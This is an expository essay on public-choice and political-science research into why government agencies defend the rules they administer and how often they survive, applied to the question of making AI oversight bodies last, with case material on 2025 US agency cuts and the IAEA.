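# Building bureaucratic constituencies with a lasting stake in AI oversight

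## Why an agency might defend the rule it administers

A bureaucratic constituency is a public body, together with the people who depend on it, that would lose money, jobs or purpose if the government repealed a rule, and so has reason to defend that rule. Economists and political scientists have written about such bodies since at least the 1950s, mostly to complain that agencies pad their budgets, protect their authority and outlive their purpose. But if officials fight for whatever pays their salaries, a legislature that wants a safety rule to last could make some salaries depend on it. People now ask whether this would work for artificial intelligence, because the bodies that several governments have set up to test or oversee frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) are young, and some exist only by executive decision.

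A rule that makes a disaster less likely benefits everybody a little, but almost nobody can point to the disaster it prevented, while the firms that must comply can see what it costs them. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with much at stake usually out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. A firm that could save ten million dollars will pay for a lobbyist, but a citizen whose yearly risk of death would rise by one in a million will not, especially when somebody else might. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that rules of this kind tend to pass when a campaigner or politician seizes on a scandal or an accident, but public attention to such events fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns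 what a solution would cost, and moves on to another problem. The firms still have a reason to oppose the rule after that happens.

An agency could give a rule a lasting defender. The legislature creates a body to run the rule and funds its posts. The people in those posts learn skills that few others have, such as how to inspect a reactor or read a licence application, and their careers come to depend on a continuing need for those skills. The agency's leaders get to know the legislators on its committees, the firms that hold its licences and the professions that supply its staff, and some of these acquire a stake of their own. When a later government tries to repeal the rule, it faces an organised opponent with expertise, allies and jobs to protect. Any of these steps can fail. A legislature can underfund the agency, experts can leave for better pay in the firms they inspect, and the allies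 may care about the agency but very little about the rule.

### Niskanen's model

The best-known formal account of what officials want comes from the American economist William Niskanen. Economists had commonly assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an essay on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen instead listed the things an official might enjoy about the job, including salary, reputation, power and patronage, and argued that all of them grow with the bureau's total budget. He built a general theory on this idea in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

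In the model, a bureau sells its output only to a sponsor, typically a legislature, and the sponsor can buy that output nowhere else. The sponsor pays a lump sum for a promised quantity. The bureau knows how much the sponsor values each quantity, but only the bureau knows its own costs, and it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget but must be able to deliver the promised quantity.

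Suppose an agency produces inspections. The legislature values Q inspections at 100Q − Q², and producing them costs 40Q + 0.5Q². Each additional inspection is worth 100 − 2Q, a little less than the one before, and costs 40 + Q, a little more. An efficient government stops where the two are equal: 100 − 2Q = 40 + Q, which gives Q = 20. Twenty inspections are worth 2,000 − 400 = 1,600 and cost 800 + 200 = 1,000, a net benefit of 600.

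The head of the bureau instead seeks the largest budget that will cover the bureau's costs. The legislature will pay up to 100Q − Q², which peaks at 2,500 for 50 units, but 50 units would cost 3,250. The head therefore chooses the quantity at which budget equals cost: 100Q − Q² = 40Q + 0.5Q², so 60Q = 1.5Q² and Q = 40. The budget and the cost are both 2,400. The legislature accepts because the deal leaves it no worse off than having no inspections. Output is twice the efficient level, and the whole net benefit of 600 is lost because the last 20 units cost 1,400 and are worth only 800. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the bureau produces too many inspections but produces each one as cheaply as anyone could.

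When costs are lower, the waste takes a different form. If inspections cost 10Q + 0.5Q², the bureau could reach its peak budget of 2,500 by carrying out 50 inspections. These would cost 1,750, leaving 750 for extra staff or better offices.

Niskanen concluded that consumers may want a bureau at the start but lose interest in preserving it if it leaves them no net benefit. After that, the main pressure to continue it is likely to come from the bureau itself and from the owners of the specialised inputs it buys. In his model, the bureau and these outside suppliers form a constituency for an activity that no longer gives the public a net benefit.

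The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a memorial essay for Niskanen that takes the idea further. According to the essay, creating an agency guarantees a permanent advocacy group for its programme, which faces only a vague and unorganised mass of taxpayers. This fits pensions or tanks much better than safety regulation. The taxpayers who each pay a few cents toward an inspectorate are indeed unorganised, but the firms it inspects are few, rich and attentive. A regulator that asks for money or defends a rule therefore has a harder fight than the agencies the theory was meant to describe.

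### How much of the model holds

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximizing official but changed how the legislature behaves. They found it odd that Niskanen's sponsor tells the bureau how much it values each level of output and then lets the bureau choose, when in real budgeting the legislature decides last. In their version, a committee pays a flat price per unit, and the result depends on which side must reveal its position first.

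If the committee reveals its demand, the bureau picks the price that brings in the most money. With the numbers above, the largest budget would come from 25 units at a price of 50, but 25 units cost 52.5 each, so the bureau settles for 24 units at 52. If the committee hides its demand and makes the bureau quote first, the bureau does best by reporting its true average cost, and the committee buys the efficient 20 units at 50 each.

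| How the budget is set | Output | Budget | Worth to the legislature | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient level | 20 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer (Niskanen) | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand, bureau sets a price | 24 | 1,248 | 1,824 | 576 |
| Bureau quotes first, committee decides | 20 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |

The official is equally greedy in the last three rows, so Miller and Moe attribute oversized government more to the legislature's habits of oversight than to the official's greed. John Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, also limits Niskanen's result, arguing on different grounds that it holds only for a bureau that can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit.

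A bureau's power also depends on what happens if the legislature rejects its offer. Niskanen's bureau succeeds because the legislature would otherwise get nothing. Jeff Gill, in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, describes a later model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in which last year's spending can continue after a proposal is rejected. A legislature that already gets 20 inspections for 1,000 has a net benefit of 600, which no other affordable offer can match, so the bureau cannot grow, and it cannot easily shrink either. When the fallback is the status quo, opponents of a rule need a majority to change it, but when the fallback is zero, as when an annual appropriation runs out, its supporters need the majority. A rule can therefore be secure in statute while the money to enforce it comes up for a vote every year.

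Evidence on budgets and officials has not supported the strong form of the theory. The first direct test appeared in *Public Choice* in 1981. Under Niskanen's bargaining model, demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that the quantity bought changes more than proportionally with price. The model also limits how demand for public employees can respond to their wages. Existing research on government activity supported neither prediction.

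In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), Julie Dolan, a political scientist at Macalester College, compared the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the US federal civil service, with those of the public. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Some 47 percent of the public wanted more for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, against fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Health officials wanted less than the public did for health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which fell under their own department. Dolan granted that the public may answer such questions carelessly and that executives know more about what the government already spends. Her result is evidence against the idea that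 officials always want more. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react to the closure of their own office, since a person can favour thrift in general and still feel strongly about losing that office.

Officials may also want only the part of the budget they can spend as they please. David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, compares two officials. Abe has ten million dollars but must spend all but $100,000 of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has one million dollars and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, so Friedman thinks officials pursue this discretionary surplus.

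Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, built a rival theory on a similar distinction. According to *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger 1995), he separates an agency's core budget, which pays for its own operations, from its programme budget, which includes money it passes on to others. Senior officials benefit from the core budget. In a welfare department, the core is a small share of the total, so campaigning for higher benefits brings its leaders trouble and little reward. A regulator's core is nearly its whole budget, though it can be small in absolute terms, because firms bear most of the cost of the rules. On this account, regulators are among the agencies with the best reason to defend their budgets.

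Dunleavy gives a reason why an agency might not defend its rule. He argues that senior officials care most about interesting work close to power, and that they will reshape their bureaux to get it, shedding routine tasks and accepting budget cuts. He calls this bureau-shaping. Inspection is routine work, so if he is right, a department's most influential officials might let the inspectors go and keep the policy unit, leaving the rule with a body that cannot enforce it.

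Neither theory fit the Australian evidence well. Dollery and Hamburger compared the bureaux of the federal budget sector in 1982–83 with those of 1991–92. Regulatory and taxing bureaux grew in number from 15 to 27 and in staff from 16,755 to 25,456, while total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030. But a bureau's share of core spending was not correlated with its growth, and the many small policy units that were expected did not appear. The changes seemed to better reflect the preferences of the centre-left government of the day.

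*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) examines the reforms that moved executive work out of British ministries and into separate agencies from 1988. It draws on interviews with 77 serving and retired officials, most of them from the very top grades. Marsh, Smith and Richards thought bureau-shaping was a better theory than budget maximising, but they found that politicians had driven the change, that some officials liked management, and that senior civil servants ended up with more of it. Officials may recall events in ways that flatter themselves. Still, both studies attribute more of the initiative to politicians than either theory does, which should temper hopes that an agency could save a rule from a determined government.

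### Officials who want to keep what they have

To defend a rule, officials need only want to keep what they already have, which is a weaker motive than wanting to maximise their budget. Someone who would never lobby for a bigger department may still lobby hard to keep the existing one.

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) describes officials it calls "conservers", who want security and convenience and generally oppose innovation because change might cost them their present position. It also describes "climbers", who seek power, income and prestige, and three types with mixed motives: "zealots", loyal to a narrow policy; "advocates", loyal to an organisation; and "statesmen", loyal to society as a whole. A zealot would defend a safety rule for its own sake, while a conserver or an advocate would defend it for as long as it kept the agency going, and would presumably accept a substitute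 that did the same. Arnold Kling, in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, notes that conservers come to dominate an organisation as its growth slows, so an older agency may become better at protecting itself but worse at most other tasks.

Downs thought that established bureaux were like politicians, in that "few die and none retire". He offered this as a hypothesis, without figures. In the Australian data, 46 of 142 bureaux disappeared within ten years, many through mergers and commercialisation.

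The argument for durability assumes that people with a stake in the rule stay to defend it, but officials can quit, and those with scarce skills have other job offers. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models officials who care about policy and serve under presidents who impose policies they dislike. In this formal model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with more extreme views may wait for the next president. As power alternates between opposed presidents, the agency loses its policy-minded moderates and keeps the strongly committed officials and those who do little work.

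Wilson doubted that money was the main thing agencies guard. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, quotes his view that they chiefly desire autonomy, by which he meant undisputed jurisdiction over a field, with few rivals and few political constraints. An agency may refuse new money because it often brings new overseers. But it will not readily give up its "critical task", the work its front-line staff do every day. In Ellison's example, the US Army Corps of Engineers responded to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 by adopting environmental goals, setting up new offices and letting citizens into its decisions, but it kept building and maintaining water projects, some with delays or changes. An agency is therefore likely to defend a rule stubbornly when administering it is the critical task, but if the rule is added to an agency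 with another purpose, the agency is likely to adapt to it while continuing its main work, as the Corps did.

### Allies and reputation

An agency's determination has limited effect without outside support. Ellison cites Jeanne Clarke and Daniel McCool on two federal natural resource agencies. The Forest Service, which had broad support, made the new environmental requirements serve its mission, while the Bureau of Reclamation, which worked in only one region of the country, adapted badly.

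In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter examines how American agencies acquired such support between the 1860s and the 1920s, and why some got their way with Congress. Officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture first built a record of doing things that no other body could do. They then used that reputation to build support among many groups, including farmers, reformers, women's clubs and businesses, so that no single party or interest controlled them. Politicians found it politically risky to refuse agencies with such broad support. The Interior Department never built comparable networks, and it stayed weak.

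*Reputation and Power* (2010), his study of the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, applies the idea to safety regulation. The agency's authority rests on what doctors, legislators, drug companies and foreign regulators believe about its competence and vigilance. Its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, raised its standing more than additional funding could have.

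An official who wants only a bigger budget has no reason to care whether the rule works. But an agency known for preventing disasters damages its reputation badly when one happens, so its interest roughly matches the purpose of the rule. The match is imperfect because the agency may also hide its mistakes or refuse every risk that could embarrass it. Carpenter's theory of reputation also rests mainly on agencies that had decades to build a record, and a new regulator has no record to defend.

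### Policies that make their own politics

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Later political scientists call this policy feedback, the idea that a policy, once in force, changes the people, groups and expectations that decide its future. Paul Pierson gave the idea its modern form in the 1990s. Policies give people resources and incentives, and people respond with plans and investments that would be hard to undo, an effect he called lock-in.

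An agency can be part of the feedback loop in which a programme creates its own defenders. Theda Skocpol traced how pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War turned the federal Bureau of Pensions into one of the government's largest agencies and a lobby for its own programme. The pensions also drew members into the main veterans' organisation, which then pressed for more generous pensions. Social Security fits the durability argument more closely. Congress created it in 1935, and during the Second World War, when it still had few beneficiaries to defend it, its administrators protected it against cutbacks. Andrea Campbell has shown how the programme later gave older Americans the means and the motive to take part in politics, and made them formidable defenders of it.

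In this case, the agency held the position until an outside constituency arrived. A safety rule pays nobody a monthly cheque, so it may never gain a constituency like pensioners. Its outside support has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from firms that have already paid to comply and do not want cheaper rivals, or from the professionals who carry out the tests. Such allies can be enough. Medicaid, which pays for the health care of poor Americans, has politically weak beneficiaries but gained powerful allies in state governors. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families, had few such allies and ended in 1996.

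In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they became law. He found that the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which had closed many loopholes, was soon largely undone, while the 1978 deregulation of air fares and routes lasted. Airlines had rebuilt their networks around open competition, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set the fares, had closed. But agencies do not always defend the rules they administer. The Board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, campaigned for the deregulation that led to its closure.

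Feedback can also erode a policy. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) described how policies undermine themselves when they impose losses that organised groups did not foresee, or when better alternatives become apparent. Rising compliance costs and slow licences are losses of this kind, and they fall on the groups best able to organise. A safety rule can also lose support because it works, since demand for the rule stops when the accidents do.

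### Capture, mission creep and three kinds of survival

An agency that needs allies will find the most attentive ones in the industry it regulates, but the alliance that makes it hard to abolish can also make it harmless to the firms. Capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described capture as a process of ageing, in which a commission begins with zeal, loses public attention, settles into routine and ends by protecting the firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors, so an agency may be captured from the start.

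Mission creep is an agency's spread into tasks beyond its original purpose, often because they bring money or standing. Downs expected agencies to widen their scope as they age and to shift their attention from doing the job to keeping the organisation going. Wilson expected more restraint, since unfamiliar tasks bring rivals and controversy. An agency short of work has less reason to avoid such tasks.

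The agency's survival, the rule's survival and the rule's effectiveness, meaning whether it still reduces the danger it was made for, are therefore separate questions. The Civil Aeronautics Board stayed open until 1985, seven years after Congress voted to end the controls it existed to run. A captured regulator and its rule can both survive while the danger grows. Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to observe. According to Gill, Jonathan Bendor and two colleagues, who modelled how legislatures monitor agencies, pointed out that members of Congress can readily find out what a tank costs but must ask the Defense Department how much security it adds. Similarly, a committee that oversees a safety regulator can count inspections but has to ask the regulator how many accidents they prevented.

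## How often agencies survive, and what protects them

Much of the belief that government agencies never die rests on *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), in which the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of 421 organisations, only 27 (about 6 percent) had ended.

His sample overstated how often agencies survive. About 175 of the 421 agencies existed in 1923. He included the rest because they existed in 1973, so they could not have died before then. All 27 deaths therefore came from the 1923 group, so about 15 percent of that group died. The sample also missed every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, which would include most short-lived agencies. And it left out agencies outside the executive departments.

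The political scientist David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the main problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the US government's official manual, which lists current and closed agencies, to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. The paper gives this as 62 percent, though 251 of 426 is 59 percent. He excluded advisory and research bodies, and the manual omits the smallest offices, so a small testing unit inside a larger agency might not appear in his data.

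Lewis counts an agency as ended if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Renaming an agency or moving it whole to another department does not count. By this definition, an agency can die while its work goes on. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, the new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. When the government set up the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four narcotics agencies, which count as four deaths even though drug enforcement grew stronger. The 59 percent therefore measures how often agencies lost their identity. Rules must have disappeared much less often, since the federal government rarely gives up a function.

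### Elections, statutes and budgets

Lewis studied what raises or lowers an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it will end in a given year if it has survived until then. His data contain 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), so the average hazard was about 4 percent. An agency that faced this risk every year would have a 66 percent chance of lasting ten years. That chance would be 82 percent with a hazard of 2 percent and 50 percent with a hazard of 6.7 percent.

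Political turnover was among the strongest influences. An agency's hazard was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power, presumably because a divided government usually leaves the agency a defender in one branch. The worst case was an agency created while one party controlled both branches and later faced with the other party in control of both. Lewis puts the increase in hazard at 236 percent, but he seems to have added the separate effects. In this kind of model they multiply, which would make the hazard nearly five times as high. War raised the hazard to about two and a half times its peacetime level, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

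An agency that Congress created by statute was about half as likely to end in a given year as one the executive created on its own authority. Closing a statutory agency normally takes another statute, and the agency also has natural supporters on the committees that wrote its law and on those that fund it.

Having its own budget gave an agency much less protection. In Lewis's data, the 62 percent of agencies with a separate line in the federal budget had a hazard of termination about 13 percent lower than the others, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. He also tested the size of an agency's first budget, for the 247 agencies where he had a figure, and again found no reliable effect.

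This is the closest statistical test of the idea that money makes an agency durable, and it gives the idea little support. But the test is crude. A budget line shows that an agency is big or separate enough to be listed, but not how many people depend on it or how hard they would fight to keep it. A first budget is also a poor measure of an agency that grew later.

### The dangerous years

Downs expected the risk to an agency to be highest at birth and to fall steadily as it gained supporters. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that the risk should rise at first. In their model, politicians do not know whether a new agency will be competent or loyal, and they learn mostly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have seen enough evidence. Agencies that get through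 this period have usually given politicians fewer reasons to close them.

Using Lewis's data, they found that an agency's risk of closing peaked around its fifth year and then declined. In their most flexible model, the odds of closing were about twice as high in year five as in year one. The early rise is less certain than the later fall, because the difference between years one and five is barely distinguishable from chance and the risk in year two looks as high as in year five. Several governments founded AI institutes in 2023 and 2024, so these are now at the ages when American agencies were most likely to close.

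Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians often say they are closing an agency to save money. When the deficit was about $100 billion smaller, the hazard of closure was roughly 50 percent higher. They argue that this is because closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving the work elsewhere and buying off the agency's supporters, while any savings come later. A separate budget line again made no clear difference.

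### Ministers and regulators in Britain

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed 723 British arm's-length public bodies between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 ended, under a broad definition that includes mergers, splits and some name changes. The political distance between the current government and the one that founded a body made no difference to its risk of ending, even though a British government with a majority in Parliament can change the law far more easily than an American president can.

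A body's purpose did matter. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of abolition that bodies representing consumers or other groups had. Greasley and Hanretty think this is because governments delegate regulation to reassure investors that the rules will not change on a whim, and abolishing the regulator would weaken that assurance. On this account, the protection comes from an outside constituency, the firms and investors who want predictable rules, rather than from the staff.

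They also offer a less comforting explanation for why a change of government had no effect. Agencies may adjust so much to each new government that ministers have no need to close them. An AI regulator could survive the same way, by enforcing its rules less strictly whenever a government hostile to it took office.

The executive agencies created by the Whitehall reforms fall outside that sample. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers them from 1989 to 2012 and finds that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the annual budget had some protection.

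The finding on performance weakens the hope that a safety agency can earn its survival by doing good work. A regulator that meets its targets every year should not expect ministers to spare it for that reason. But official targets measure only part of what an agency does, and a regulator that visibly prevented a disaster might fare better.

### International secretariats

International organisations also cease to exist fairly often. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count in which 218 of the 561 organisations created since 1815, or 39 percent, had ended. To find out why some last, they sampled 150 organisations. By 2014, 89 of these still existed, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had merged into another body, and 36 had ended without a replacement.

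The size of the secretariat, meaning its permanent staff, was the clearest predictor of whether an organisation died. In the model for the years since 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had about a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. In the model that begins in 1815, they had about a quarter. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council Comecon, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. War between members, economic decline and competition from rival bodies had no clear effect on death. Treaty clauses that make an organisation easier to adapt did not help it survive either.

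This is the statistical finding closest to the argument for a bureaucratic constituency. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff can broker compromises, find new work in a crisis and recruit allies. For example, when the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other states to give more and kept operating.

But large staffs may be a sign of strong support as well as a cause of survival, since governments hire more people for organisations they intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. They also took staff numbers from the last year of each organisation's record, so one that shrank before it died would look as if it had always been small. They checked older yearbooks and found only two organisations that had lost staff, but exact figures were missing for 50 of the 150, mostly those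 that had failed. Staff size gave no protection against replacement by a successor.

Some organisations survive without working well. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 52 percent of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which keep their offices open but make little progress on their goals. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade group that five North African states founded in 1988, went eighteen years without a full meeting but did not formally disband.

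Gray argues that whether an organisation stays alive or becomes a zombie depends largely on its ability to attract able staff and on their freedom to make policy. A secretariat in a city where few skilled people want to live therefore starts at a disadvantage. If she is right, jobs alone may keep a body in existence, but it needs able staff with real authority to stay useful. A change of purpose can also revive an organisation. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper after 1990. The change did nothing for its original goal.

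When an international organisation ends, its work often passes to another body, as happens with agencies in Washington. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major international organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to a successor in 21 cases. The International Refugee Organization, for instance, shaped the design of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees.

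### What insulation did for American agencies

Insulation means design features that limit political control of an agency, such as fixed terms for its leaders. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested whether these features lengthen an agency's life. He used almost the same data as in 2002, which covered 423 agencies, with 250 endings and a median duration of ten years. He then estimated each agency's chance of surviving fifty years, holding its other characteristics at their average.

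| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies the executive created |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% for other agencies |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

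Regulators again did well, with a 48 percent chance of reaching fifty years against 25 percent for other agencies. Agencies under a single administrator were about three times as likely to last fifty years as commissions, which are run by a board. A board helped only when its members also had fixed terms and came from both parties. These figures are model estimates, because the data end in 1997 and few of the agencies had been observed for fifty years by then. The figure for fixed terms is the least certain in the table.

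Lewis thinks that insulation from the president protects agencies mainly by keeping their policies acceptable to Congress. Presidents change often, and each can push an ordinary agency's policy far from what most legislators want. The median legislator's views change much more slowly, so an agency that the president cannot easily steer tends to stay close to them, and Congress has less reason to close it. In support, he notes that agencies with fixed terms and party limits lived longer, even though these features create no legal obstacle to closure. But he had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed the link between insulation and moderate policy instead of demonstrating it. If he is right, these agencies lasted because they gave legislators little cause for complaint, and their officials may not have needed to fight for their survival.

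Insulating agencies from political control has costs, as Harry Truman found. As a senator in the 1930s, he wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways so that changing administrations could not interfere. As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and beyond his control, and he came to support a single transport department.

Insulation also slows presidents down more than it stops them. Lewis cites an estimate by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms, by filling vacancies.

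### The test of 2025

Lewis's figures come from a period when presidents generally accepted that they needed Congress to close a statutory agency. In 2025, President Donald Trump's second administration showed how far it could go toward closing such agencies without a new law.

The US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid, had a basis in a 1998 statute. In early 2025 the administration froze its spending, put most of its staff on leave and cancelled more than four-fifths of its programmes. A federal judge found in March that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order within two weeks. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained.

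The Department of Education, which Congress created in 1979, still exists in law but lost nearly half its staff. A judge ordered the government to reinstate the dismissed employees, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead while the case continued. That month the Court also lifted a lower court's block on plans for mass layoffs at many other agencies.

By Lewis's measure, the aid agency would probably count as dead, since it lost its identity and most of its work, while the Department of Education would count as alive. The measure does not capture cases where a department keeps its name but loses half its staff. For a safety regulator, losing staff may be a greater danger than being abolished, because the statute would still require inspections that the agency no longer had the staff to carry out.

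The cuts also complicate the idea that officials will defend their agency, because an administration can pay them to leave without having to defeat them in Congress. In August 2025 the head of the federal personnel office expected the government to end the year with about 300,000 fewer workers, and said that about four-fifths of them would leave voluntarily, many through paid offers to resign.

Protected funding spared the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the yearly appropriations fight, but did not protect it from a hostile director or a new statute. The bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so Congress does not have to vote on it each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most work and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. In April the bureau tried to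 dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a judge blocked the dismissals. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

Since 1935, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* had protected fixed terms. In that case the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several bodies with fixed terms without giving a cause. He also removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June. In May the Court let him keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, out of office while their cases continued, but suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. It did the same for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in July and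 for Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission in September. In December it heard argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

Lewis listed the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the few agencies outside normal White House budget review, which was one of the features with the largest effects on survival. In February 2025 Trump also ordered independent regulators to submit their major rules to the White House and gave its budget office more say over their spending. The boards still existed at the end of the year, but by the December argument their dismissed members had been out of office for months. An official with a term of five or seven years can lose much of it while the courts decide whether the law protected the job.

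## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an organisation of about 180 states, based in Vienna, that helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. It opened in 1957 and few people expect it to close, which is one reason some people who want a lasting overseer for artificial intelligence propose an "IAEA for AI". But its inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and they cannot account for a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium there.

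### Two jobs in one Statute

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for peaceful use. The agency was created with a wider purpose, but it distributed little uranium because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly. Under Article II of its founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy does to make the world more peaceful, healthier and richer. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives or supervises does not further any military purpose. The agency therefore has a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it.

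The founders did not want a large body of career officials. Under Article VII, the agency should keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The director general serves a four-year term and answers to a Board of Governors that now has 35 member states. Most professional staff work on fixed-term contracts and normally leave within seven years, so they have less to lose from a change of policy than a civil servant who expects to spend thirty years in the same office.

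The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the agency a lasting task. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. No single legislature can repeal it, so it is harder to remove than a domestic statute, though a state can leave by giving three months' notice.

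Safeguards resemble an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's own records, measure some of the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anybody moved it between visits. For each accounting period they then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

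A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, or they may be stuck in the pipes or reflect measurement errors. The inspectors compare the gap with the expected measurement error and with the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The method gets weaker as plants grow, since a 1 percent error in a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year amounts to 8 kilograms. It also covers only material that the state has declared.

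### What developing states get

Many members have no nuclear power plant and no plans for one. They joined largely for technical cooperation, through which the agency supplies equipment, training and experts for uses such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and insect pest control. Members pay for this programme mainly through a voluntary fund with a target for each state. In allocating projects and buying equipment, the secretariat has since 1997 taken "due account" of whether a state pays its target, according to VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from a Vienna research centre. A government that wants a cancer clinic therefore has a reason to keep paying. For decades a formula called shielding also spared poorer members much of the cost of safeguards.

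In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich draws on the agency's archives and interviews to argue that its seemingly contradictory dual mandate was essential to its legitimacy. When governments negotiated the Statute in 1956, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed outside help, while states that already had bombs would escape them. Technical cooperation gave the countries that needed help something in exchange for accepting inspection. Diplomats have treated the two sides as a bargain ever since. When the Board agreed in 2003 to a rare increase in the safeguards budget, the package also raised the target for technical cooperation.

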